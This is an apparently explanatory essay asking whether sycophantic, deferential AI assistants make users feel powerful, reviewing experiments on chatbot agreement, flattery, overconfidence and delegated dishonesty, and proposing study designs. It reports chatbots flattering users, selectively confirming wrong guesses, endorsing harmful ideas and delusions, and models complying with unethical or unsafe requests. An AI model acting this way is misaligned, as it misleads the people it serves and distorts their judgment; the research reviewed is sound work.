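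With a fair sample, she would probably have discovered her mistake. If the supplier is late half the time, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of three randomly chosen deliveries was on time, and a single on-time delivery shows that he isn't always late.

Her arithmetic is correct, and she need not be vain or eager to blame anyone. Her only mistake is about how the chatbot chose the examples. If she knew that it would show her three late deliveries whichever explanation was true, she would see that they favor neither and stay at even odds.

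Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result. When evidence comes from the real world, a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule gradually comes to favor the explanation that predicts it best. If the true explanation is among those she is considering, her belief in it approaches 100%. When the chatbot instead generates evidence as if the user's guess were true, the average belief across many users does not change.

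For example, suppose the initial evidence makes one explanation 60% likely and another 40% likely. Of 100 users, 60 tell the chatbot they guess the first explanation and 40 tell it they guess the second. After a long series of examples, each user is almost certain of their own guess, and many of them are wrong. As a group they have learned nothing, because their average belief in the first explanation is still 60%.

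The reasoner in the proof has no emotions, so feeling powerful plays no part in her overconfidence.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with another mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* explains the cycle. A user mentions a hunch, such as a secret pattern in stock prices, and the chatbot affirms it. She becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms.

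Real chatbots could speed up this cycle, because they may agree more with a user who grows surer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models became more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded. They were more sycophantic after "I am convinced" than after "I believe", and more after "I believe" than after a plain statement. Questions led to almost no sycophancy, scoring 24 percentage points lower than other messages on the institute's scale. The café owner might avoid much of the problem by asking "How often is my supplier late?" instead of saying that he always is.

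### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and try to work out the rule. Many guess something like "numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

The 557 participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a number sequence, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the next two. Every sequence was supposed to obey the true rule, but the chatbot's other instructions varied. For someone who had guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. A third chatbot gave random even numbers from a fixed list, regardless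 of the guess. An ordinary chatbot had no special instructions about choosing sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who used either one became more confident, though fewer than one in ten found the rule. Among those who saw confirming sequences but didn't find it, confidence rose by 10.5 points. Because their guesses were wrong, this increase is much better evidence of overconfidence than a rise in certainty about gun control.

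A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise does not seem to have worsened the ordinary chatbot's influence. Like the third experiment on political opinions, this result suggests that the choice of information matters more than praise.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Slightly more people found the rule with contradicting sequences than with confirming ones, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.14). Random sequences had a much clearer advantage. About 16% of the people who saw them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences, so some may have given up in frustration. Even if everyone who gave no rating had failed, roughly a quarter of the random-sequence group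 would have found the rule.

The experiment had no group without a chatbot, and people are also bad at this puzzle on their own. In Wason's original version, participants proposed their own sequences and usually chose ones that fitted their guess. The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot helps much less than a random list of examples would, but a person working alone might have become just as sure of a wrong answer.

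The puzzle also exposes the problem unusually well, because the most tempting guesses are narrower than the true rule. Any sequence of even numbers that goes up by two fits both, so a chatbot can confirm the guess indefinitely without stating anything false. Many real mistakes are easier to uncover. If the café owner guesses that her sales tax is 5% and it is 8%, a chatbot would have difficulty finding true examples that support her guess.

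### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

In the number puzzle, the chatbot could inform people only through the sequences it chose. Ordinary advice also contains facts and objections the user may not have considered, and a chatbot can slant its advice and still include some of them.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how such advice affects 30 kinds of decision that economists often study. Some, such as estimating a taxpayer's bill from a schedule of rates, had correct answers. Others, such as choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger, depended on people's preferences.

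Each of the 1,510 participants completed ten tasks. In each task, they first stated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a lot or sending little. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without a chatbot. In another third, they spent a few minutes before deciding discussing the decision with a chatbot whose instructions imitated ordinary consumer products. In the rest, they used a more sycophantic version, instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

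The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and in each of the 30 tasks it agreed with users and flattered them on average. If users took this slant at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

The average decisions of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot and 0.81 apart after people used the ordinary chatbot. Both sides moved towards each other by a similar amount. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart.

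In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about 1.00, nearly the same as without a chatbot. The extra agreement canceled most of the benefit but did not make people more extreme than they would have been on their own.

One likely reason for the convergence is that 38% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user. In the supplier example, the owner's belief rose to 89% because she saw only late deliveries. If the chatbot had shown her four late deliveries and one on-time delivery, they would still have supported her suspicion overall, but they would have refuted the claim that the supplier is always late.

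Conlon and Schwardmann found other signs that information was responsible. The two sides moved closer together when the chatbot stated more objective facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Time spent chatting made no apparent difference, so the conversations probably did more than give people a chance to reflect.

The researchers also suggest that people expect chatbots to be sycophantic and discount what they say. A user who knows that her assistant praises every plan can treat mild praise as a warning. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less. However, regular users may differ in other ways, and the explanation fits poorly with Rathje and colleagues' finding that participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased.

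People who feel powerful tend to give less weight to other people's estimates. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved towards the side they had been leaning against, even though the chatbot had agreed with them and flattered them. A few minutes of this treatment may not have made them feel powerful. If it did, either the feeling did not make them discount advice, or the useful information they received outweighed that effect. The researchers did not measure how powerful participants felt, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

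The results may not extend to politics or family quarrels, where people have more at stake than a few dollars. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement could have stronger effects on issues tied to people's identity. But even on gun control, the chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The number puzzle is the only one of these experiments in which an ordinary chatbot made people more confident in a mistaken belief, and in that experiment it provided little besides examples.

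### When more confidence is not overconfidence

People also became more confident after using Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant improvement. When both confidence and accuracy rise, overconfidence can go up, go down or stay the same.

Suppose the café owner answers ten questions about tax. Without help, she is 60% sure of her answers on average and gets five right, so she is overconfident by 10 percentage points. With a chatbot, she is 70% sure and gets seven right, so she is more confident but no longer overconfident. If she had become 70% sure and still got only five right, her overconfidence would have doubled to 20 points.

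Conlon and Schwardmann report the gains in confidence and accuracy separately and on different scales, so it is unclear from their results which of these outcomes is closer to what happened. The results do show that a rise in confidence alone is poor evidence of harm.

Participants became surer of the decisions they had revised, but not surer that their first inclination had been right. They grew more certain that the best answer lay close to the one they had finally chosen. The researchers also asked how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a fixed threshold, such as sending more than half of the $3. On that question, the ordinary chatbot did not widen the gap between participants who leaned to opposite sides.

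Overconfidence is a more serious possibility with the more sycophantic chatbot, which also raised people's certainty but had a less robust benefit for their accuracy. It mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often than the ordinary chatbot. Many of the 30 tasks had no correct answer, and the ordinary chatbot made people more confident in those as well. In such tasks, like deciding how much to give a stranger, there is no way to tell whether a person who feels surer is overconfident or has just thought it through.

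In See and colleagues' coin experiment, people who recalled having power grew more confident without learning anything about the coins. A chatbot conversation, by contrast, nearly always supplies some information, so some of the confidence that follows may be deserved. To look for an effect like that of power, researchers would have to measure users' confidence about questions the chatbot had not discussed.

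### How much agreement users want

Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that companies would profit from making chatbots more and more agreeable. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

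The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency had not increased since 2024. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Ordinary chatbots may already agree about as much as their users want.

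*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, the objective version still answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic.

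The researchers then had 200 Americans talk with one of these versions about content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one for respect, trust and satisfaction. Its average respect rating was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. The ordinary version scored about as well as the sycophantic ones on all three measures.

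Naveed and Fain measured respect by asking participants how far they agreed that "The LLM treated my viewpoint respectfully". Participants were therefore judging the chatbot's manners, not their own status. Someone could give the top score without feeling any more important or more able to influence people. Naveed and Fain did not ask about power.

The results also don't show whether people minded the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. The objective version had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and correct mistakes directly, while the sycophantic versions had instructions to be warm. A chatbot that disagreed just as often but more gently might have scored better.

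Yuan Sun explains in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* that people often recognize excessive flattery but have more trouble noticing when a chatbot shifts its position towards theirs in a neutral tone. Participants in Sun's research often found a chatbot more authentic when it did this. If so, a user who is proud of seeing through compliments may still be influenced by a chatbot that quietly adopts their view.

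Naveed and Fain also measured users' confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 9.7% with the most sycophantic version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Confidence fell more often with the most sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, so these figures don't clearly show that honest criticism lowers confidence and agreement protects it. On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points on the five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions.

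That does not contradict Rathje and colleagues. They found a rise of four percentage points, which equals only 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and Naveed and Fain's study, with about 50 people per version, was too small to detect an effect of that size. Naveed and Fain also had no group that discussed something else or used no chatbot, so they cannot tell how much of the general rise came from talking to an AI.

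In a separate study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI grader that did not know which version each person had used rated the final emails equally good across all four. For a task as simple as the café owner's letter to her supplier, a more critical assistant might make her work harder without improving the letter.

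## Does a deferential AI put its user in a position of power?

Even without measurements of how powerful chatbot users feel, we can compare the café owner's situation with those in which psychologists have looked for the effects of power. The table includes her, a participant in a typical power experiment, and a chief executive whose colleagues flatter him.

| | Laboratory participant given power | Flattered chief executive | User of a deferential AI |
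|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what another person wants | Yes in assigned roles, such as setting someone's pay; only in memory in recall tasks | Yes: jobs, pay, recommendations to other boards | None over the AI, as far as anyone knows |
| Freedom from dependence | For a few minutes | Partial: he needs staff, directors and investors | Needs other people less, but a company's product more |
| Obedience | Sometimes | From subordinates | Usually, within the company's limits |
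| Agreement | Seldom part of the experiment | Often, some of it feigned | Often |
| Praise | Seldom part of the experiment | Often | Often, though models differ |
| Freedom from consequences | Nearly complete | Limited: the board can dismiss him | Nearly complete in how she treats the AI, but not in what she does with its answers |
| Esteem from someone whose opinion counts | No | Yes, from other business leaders | Only if she respects the AI's judgment |

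The café owner gets agreement and praise from her assistant but no control, which is roughly the reverse of what a laboratory participant typically gets. She is more like the chief executive, mostly because both are flattered. Among chief executives, overconfidence was much more strongly related to flattery than to any measure of power, so if an assistant makes her overconfident in the way some executives are, flattery is the more likely cause.

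The café owner might still feel powerful, since remembering a time when they had power made people more confident in some experiments. But those people were remembering a real person who had cared what they decided. To feel powerful over a chatbot, she would probably have to experience it as a person with lower status than her.

### What the user controls

If the chatbot values anything the café owner can give or withhold, it is most likely approval. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, as it explains in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

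But a user's rating is one of a vast number, and it can affect only a later version of the model. Training a model to win approval also doesn't show that it wants approval, just as breeding sheep for wool doesn't show that sheep want to grow it. If researchers found good evidence that AI systems have wants that a user can frustrate, the comparison with a manager would be much stronger.

For now, she is more like a hotel guest. The staff do what guests ask, agree with them about the weather and compliment their choice of wine, but the hotel hires the staff and decides what they may do for guests. OpenAI's arrangements are similar. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Guests can enjoy this deference,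 and even come to expect it elsewhere, without thinking they run the hotel.

### How far assistants defer

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company restored an earlier version the following week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the updated model endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

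OpenAI also acknowledged that such answers can be unsettling and cause distress. Flattery may stop working once a user notices it, because she may feel that the assistant is managing her rather than admiring her. The flattered chief executives seldom had this problem, since their colleagues took care to disguise their flattery.

OpenAI's current rules separate obedience from agreement more clearly. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, bases the company's guidance for models on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model should work out what people want instead of following their words literally, but should not tell them what it thinks they want to hear.

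*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a case almost exactly like the café owner's, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as her decision. An assistant that followed this rule would question the café owner's harsh letter to the supplier but write it if she still wanted it, so it would obey her without automatically agreeing with her.

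OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these aims, so they may agree with users much more than the rules intend.

How much an assistant defers also depends on its assigned role. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six language models roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous-chef, and had them talk to each other. Among people, subordinates tend to say "I" more and "we" less than their superiors. GPT-4.1 did the same. First-person singular pronouns made up 2.3% of its words as the subordinate and 1.7% as the superior.

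The models also deferred slightly more to superiors. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests from a superior, compared with 5.2% from a subordinate. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* adds that lower-status models copied their partners' style of language more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

No human took part in these conversations, so they cannot show whether people feel superior to a model that talks like a subordinate. A user would hardly notice the change in pronouns, which amounts to fewer than one extra "I" or "my" in every hundred words. Deference is also adjustable. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, reports that the GPT models stopped favoring superiors when the researchers told them to ignore differences in rank. A developer who presents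 an assistant as a junior clerk may therefore get more deference from it than one who presents it as a tax adviser, even with the same underlying model.

Users face very few consequences for treating an assistant badly. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules, effective November 12, on abusive behavior towards the company's models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) explains that the rules apply only in extreme cases, where someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Frustration and pushback are still allowed.

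The main penalty for bullying Claude is that it ends the conversation. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. Users can therefore be impatient and unreasonable with an AI at less risk than most chief executives would face for treating their staff that way. A café owner who is merely impatient and unreasonable with Claude all day risks nothing, but her bookkeeper might resign, work more slowly or answer back if she treated him the same way.

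### Depending on the assistant and looking up to it

A person with power usually needs others less than they need her. The café owner may need her chatbot a great deal, and the company that makes it can change it without asking her. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, and none of them had decided how much it would flatter them or when it would stop. OpenAI promised users more say, including a choice of personalities, and she can switch to another company's assistant. That limits the company's power over her, but she still depends on some company's product.

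Depending on a machine may not bring the benefits of depending on a person. An employee who has to read his boss's moods gets practice at seeing things from someone else's side. The café owner gets the same help from her chatbot whether or not she thinks about how it might see things, so she could become as dependent as the employee without becoming any more observant.

Some people do become attentive to an AI. The participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) had intimate or romantic relationships with chatbots. They generally felt that they directed these relationships, but some thought the AI could dominate them through their emotional dependency. As they grew more attached, controlling their partner with strict prompts began to feel wrong. One said that abandoning the AI "would be irresponsible of me". The theories of power predict that control makes people less considerate, but these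 users became more considerate. They are an unusual group, though, so their behavior is a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot they use for routine tasks such as invoices.

Other users treat the AI as an authority. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models rate each conversation for several kinds of risk, on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check, more than 95% of the models' ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly lenient test when there are only four levels.

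They also rated "authority projection", which ranges from a user telling Claude that it is the expert on some subject to a user submitting completely. In severe cases, people called Claude "Master", described themselves as its servants and asked its permission for routine decisions. Such cases were rare. They occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations but were less common than severe signs of vulnerability, which appeared in about one in 300.

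Sharma and colleagues then sorted 539 of the flagged conversations by the role that the AI played:

- Most often it was an expert, mentor or adviser.
- The next most common group reversed the hierarchy. These users put themselves above the AI, made it use titles such as "Master" for them, and scripted its obedience.
- In smaller groups, the AI was the user's owner or master, a spiritual being, or a parent or partner.

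The researchers suggest that conversations in which the AI plays the servant might reinforce "an inflated self-perception of authority or control". The power hypothesis predicts a very similar effect, but the study did not test for it.

The size of this group is also very weak evidence of how many users play the master. The researchers were looking for people who submit to an AI, and their classifier picked up these conversations by mistake. It could have missed nearly all the others like them, so the true number might be much higher. Even a good count would leave out users who give ordinary commands, like the café owner who asks for a harsher letter but doesn't ask the chatbot to call her anything.

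Sharma and colleagues consider people "disempowered" if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is not the opposite of power as psychologists define it, and someone can meet all three conditions and still feel immensely powerful. In some conversations, Claude assured users that they really were prophets or divine beings.

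In others, people sent relatives or romantic partners messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had given the orders but did not feel in charge of the result. The café owner might feel the same way when her supplier calls to ask about the letter.

### Using an assistant on other people

A user with no power over her assistant can still exercise power through it, and can tell it what ethical standards to apply. Gratch and Fast draw on earlier research about people who act through human agents. These people can believe they are behaving ethically while treating those affected less kindly. They also receive less blame for lapses and expect less retaliation.

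Suppose the café owner has a chatbot reject 30 applicants for a job. She has real power over them because she controls something each of them wants, and the chatbot spares her the awkwardness of telling them. *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2023) describes how human teammates normally show concern for each other and object when a colleague behaves badly, and how these checks also weaken when people deal with one another through virtual assistants.

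Later experiments found a large effect of this kind on honesty. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that 5% of participants cheated when they did a task themselves, compared with over 80% when they could give an AI a vague goal such as maximizing profit. *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, from the Max Planck Society, reports that cheating was less common when people had to give the machine explicit rules. A vague goal seems to have let people benefit from dishonesty without asking for it.

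The same researchers found that language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed plainly unethical instructions more often than humans did. Newer models may refuse more often. But employees have always been able to guess what a manager wants and do some of his dirty work without being asked, and an assistant that infers its user's wishes could do the same for someone with no employees.

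The user might behave worse simply because she is further from the consequences, even if she doesn't feel powerful. This therefore belongs in the table's row on consequences, and it is a poor test of whether an assistant's deference makes her feel powerful.

### Four explanations

If a person changes after using a deferential assistant, a feeling of power is one of at least four possible reasons. The assistant may instead have given her one-sided information, raised her opinion of herself, or taught her habits that she repeats with people. Each explanation fits some reported results better than others.

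| Explanation | Why the user changes | A result that fits | A result that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt power | Being obeyed makes her feel in charge | People felt more in control of a smart home through a butler than through a "buddy" | A more humanlike style did not strengthen the effect of agreement on judgment |
| One-sided information | She hears mostly facts and examples that support her | Sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme than disagreeable ones did only when the chatbots gave facts | People also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence after talking about politics |
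| Validation of the self | Approval raises her opinion of herself | Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident | People's self-ratings had not risen after three weeks with an agreeable chatbot |
| Habit | She repeats with people what worked with the machine | People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more negative emails to a subordinate than people who had praised it | People who were curt with voice assistants were no ruder to others |

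Fast and Schroeder suggested that assistants make people feel powerful by seeming like low-ranking humans. If so, a more humanlike assistant should make its user feel more powerful, and its agreement should affect the user's judgment more. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imagined disputes, a humanlike tone made no significant difference.

This is weak evidence against felt power. The experiment varied how human the adviser seemed, but Fast and Schroeder's idea also requires the adviser to have low rank, and one who judges your quarrel is hardly acting like a servant. The participants also read only one reply and gave no orders. A formal butler might make people feel more powerful than a friendly equal who sounds more human, as seems to have happened in the smart home.

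The evidence for one-sided information is stronger, at least for beliefs about the world, because the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise in the number puzzle. One-sided information could also make users seem poor at taking other people's perspectives. When Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In some, the AI confidently diagnosed a person it had no contact with as a narcissist.

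If a chatbot wrongly tells the café owner that her supplier is manipulating her, she may think hard about his point of view and still misunderstand it. A researcher who measured only how accurately she understood him might conclude that the chatbot had made her self-centered, when in fact it had misinformed her.

Validation is a more natural explanation than information for why people come away with a higher opinion of themselves. A young musician interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) described an AI that acted as a supporter rather than an obedient subordinate. She said it kept reminding her of her good qualities, and she credited this reassurance with making her feel more able to pursue her ambitions.

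Another woman in the same research said male colleagues took her more seriously after she began using AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings. She may have felt more powerful because she had gained real influence over people. A questionnaire on the sense of power would measure the change but would not show whether it came from the assistant's deference or from better emails.

The users most affected by validation should differ from those most affected by feeling powerful. Praise means more from someone whose judgment you respect, so people who treat the AI as a mentor should gain the most confidence from its praise. People who treat it as a servant should gain less from its praise but feel the most powerful. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues flagged, users treated the AI as a mentor more often than as a servant, although the study's method makes that comparison unreliable.

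Habit explains changes in behavior better than it explains changes in belief, and it does not require the user to think less of anyone. The café owner might send the supplier two curt lines about Thursday's delivery while still liking him and believing he does his best.

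## Study designs that could test the idea

No published experiment seems to have varied how deferential an AI is and then measured both its users' sense of power and the usual effects of power. Researchers could run one by instructing a chatbot to agree or disagree with users and measuring both outcomes with existing methods. It would be harder to show that a feeling of power caused any changes, because one-sided information, validation and habit can cause some of the same ones.

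### Separating obedience from agreement

The café owner gives her AI assistant orders and it agrees with her in the same conversation, so either giving orders or being agreed with could affect her. A two-by-two experiment would separate the two effects by varying who gives the orders and whether the AI agrees.

In one possible study, participants have 20 minutes to plan a small café. Each first writes down a few opinions, such as where the café should be and what a coffee should cost. Some participants are then in charge, so they decide what to work on and the AI drafts whatever they ask for. For the others, the AI chooses the tasks and they write what it tells them to. Within each arrangement, half of the participants have an AI that agrees with their opinions, and half have one that gives each opinion's strengths and weaknesses. A fifth group plans the café alone with a printed checklist.

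Sharma and colleagues found users who played Claude's master and others who played its servant, so both arrangements occur in real life. The AI should not praise anyone in this experiment, because the effects of praise would be hard to separate from the effects of agreement. A later experiment could add praise.

The group that works alone is a neutral comparison, which many studies of power lacked. It is essential here because taking orders from a machine may make people feel powerless.

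After the planning, everyone does tasks unrelated to cafés, such as answering general knowledge questions. These tasks are the most informative part of the experiment because a feeling of power should affect people's confidence in their answers as well as in their café plans. An AI that mentions only the advantages of a location can also make someone too confident about that location, but it gives her no reason to be more confident about general knowledge.

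The table shows what each explanation predicts for these unrelated tasks, compared with people who worked alone.

| | Felt power | One-sided information | Validation of the self | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives orders, AI agrees | Largest rise in confidence, less attention to others | No change | Confidence rises | Curter messages to people |
| User gives orders, AI is balanced | Smaller changes of the same kind | No change | No change | Curter messages to people |
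| AI gives orders and agrees | Little or no change | No change | Confidence rises | No change |
| AI gives orders and is balanced | No change, or a fall in confidence | No change | No change | No change |

The clearest test is to have people give orders to a balanced AI, one that doesn't flatter them or hide the drawbacks of their ideas. If they still become overconfident about trivia, feeling powerful is the best of the four explanations.

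If agreement affects users by making them feel powerful, it should have a stronger effect when it comes from an AI that takes orders. Agreement from a mentor may have a stronger effect if what matters is feeling validated.

### Measuring the sense of power

Studies should ask users how much power they feel they have at that moment. *The Source of Power Matters* reports an experiment in which men in a military context imagined a woman of either lower or higher rank than themselves. Those who imagined a lower-ranked woman reported more power at that moment (2.9 versus 2.2 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups hardly differed on a questionnaire about their power in general. A chatbot could easily have a brief effect that a general questionnaire would miss. *Redefining power in social psychology* describes a newer questionnaire, the Episodic Empowerment Scale, which Bartholomaeus and colleagues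 designed for moments when a person gains or loses power.

Researchers should also measure power over others separately from personal power, which is freedom from other people's influence. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* has five statements for each, such as "People take orders from me" and "I have full control over what I do". In its validation studies, power over others made people less likely to ask for advice, while personal power made them more likely to. An assistant that increased both might leave advice-seeking unchanged, and a single score for power would not show why. Researchers should also ask users how much power they feel over the AI, since they could feel a lot without feeling more able to influence people.

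Participants who realize that a study is about power may give the answers they think the researchers want. *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives* put a rating of momentary power between ratings of energy and strength to disguise the study's focus. Körner and colleagues hid four words about power among 16 others.

The order of the questions matters too. Asking about power first might bring it to mind and create an effect that wouldn't otherwise occur, while asking last lets the earlier tasks influence the answer. Researchers could randomize the order and check whether it makes a difference.

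### Measuring confidence and attention to others

Unlike simple bets, a better method makes it worthwhile for people to state their true confidence, whether or not they like risk.

For example, a participant says she is 70% sure that an answer is right. The computer then draws a number from 0 to 100. If it draws 70 or less, she wins $1 if her answer is right. If it draws a higher number, such as 80, she instead gets an 80% chance of winning the dollar, whether or not her answer is right. If she had exaggerated and said 90%, the same draw would have left her depending on an answer she thinks is only 70% likely to be right. If she had said 50%, a draw of 60 would have given her a 60% chance instead of her 70% chance. She therefore does best by telling the truth. Researchers can then use her answers to calculate the usual overconfidence score.

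To measure how people use advice, researchers can have participants estimate several quantities before the café task, so that the AI cannot influence their first estimates. After the task, researchers can show them another person's estimates as advice. These should come from a real person and differ from the participant's own.

Perspective-taking is harder to measure well. The forehead letter and the sarcastic restaurant message are poor choices because their results failed to replicate. One alternative is to measure the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices. Psychologists have reproduced this effect in large samples. Participants choose between two options and guess what percentage of the others chose the same one. The researchers know the true percentage, so they can pay for accurate guesses.

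Another option is the director task, in which a participant moves objects on a set of shelves as instructed by someone who can't see all of them. If the participant can see three candles and the other person can see only the larger two, "the small candle" means the medium one. People often reach for the smallest, and this error is also well established. But power may not affect how often people make it, so researchers would need to check.

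Finally, each participant could write to another participant, asking them to redo a piece of work. Each recipient would rate how considerate the message was without knowing which group the writer was in. This would be the best test for a habit of giving curt orders.

### Checking how much the assistants defer

An instruction to agree does not guarantee that a chatbot will, so researchers have to check its behavior. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, offer a way to do this for factual claims. They send a model many messages about the same claim, some from users who seem to believe it and some from users who seem to doubt it. Other models estimate how likely the claim sounds in each message and in each reply. The researchers then calculate how far the replies move with the users' apparent beliefs:

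log-odds in the reply = baseline + (Pander Score / 100) × log-odds in the user's message

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model treats a claim as 50% likely when the user seems undecided. A user who sounds 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. With a score of 20, the log-odds in the reply rise by a fifth of that, or 0.28, and the claim sounds 57% likely. It would sound 73% likely with a score of 70, and still 50% likely with a score of 0. The published score averages the slopes for 349 claims.

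In August 2026, the leading models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the messages assigned a task, the scores ranged from 17 to 70. All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested deferred more when given a task, even though the researchers counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim mattered.

In the two-by-two experiment, users who are in charge will mostly send instructions, so a supposedly balanced AI may agree with them more than with users who are taking its orders. Researchers who meant to change only who gives the orders would then also change how much the AI agrees. To avoid this, they should measure how much each version of the AI agrees with the kind of message its users will send, and adjust its instructions until the two agreeing versions match and the two balanced versions match.

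The Pander Score covers single messages in English and does not measure praise. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) rates whole conversations with eight statements, such as that the chatbot "Showed excessive flattery". It measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. In the café experiment, the agreeing versions should score higher on uncritical agreement but not on the other two.

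Users can also change a chatbot's behavior, for example by telling it to stop agreeing with everything. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) dealt with a similar problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, where they varied how much an AI tried to form a relationship with its user. They altered the model's internal activity directly, and users' requests cannot easily override such changes. The same technique might work for deference.

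### A group with real power

If people who ordered an AI around scored the same on tests as people who worked alone, the AI might have had no effect, or the tests might be unable to detect the effects of power. Researchers can check the second possibility by giving other participants real power and testing them too.

Each of these participants would read another person's café plan and decide whether that person gets a bonus of $1 or $5. A comparison group would judge the same plans knowing that a random draw will set the bonus, so only the first group would control something the other person wants. The payments have to be real, and the researchers should first test whether making the decision makes people feel powerful. Körner and colleagues dropped a task in which participants unscrambled sentences related to power after finding that it made no difference to how powerful they felt (4.46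 in the high-power group and 4.57 in the low-power group).

If control over pay made people overconfident and ordering an AI around did not, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If neither had an effect, we would learn little about AI, but the result would add to the doubts about the older research on power. If only the AI had an effect, the cause would probably be something other than power.

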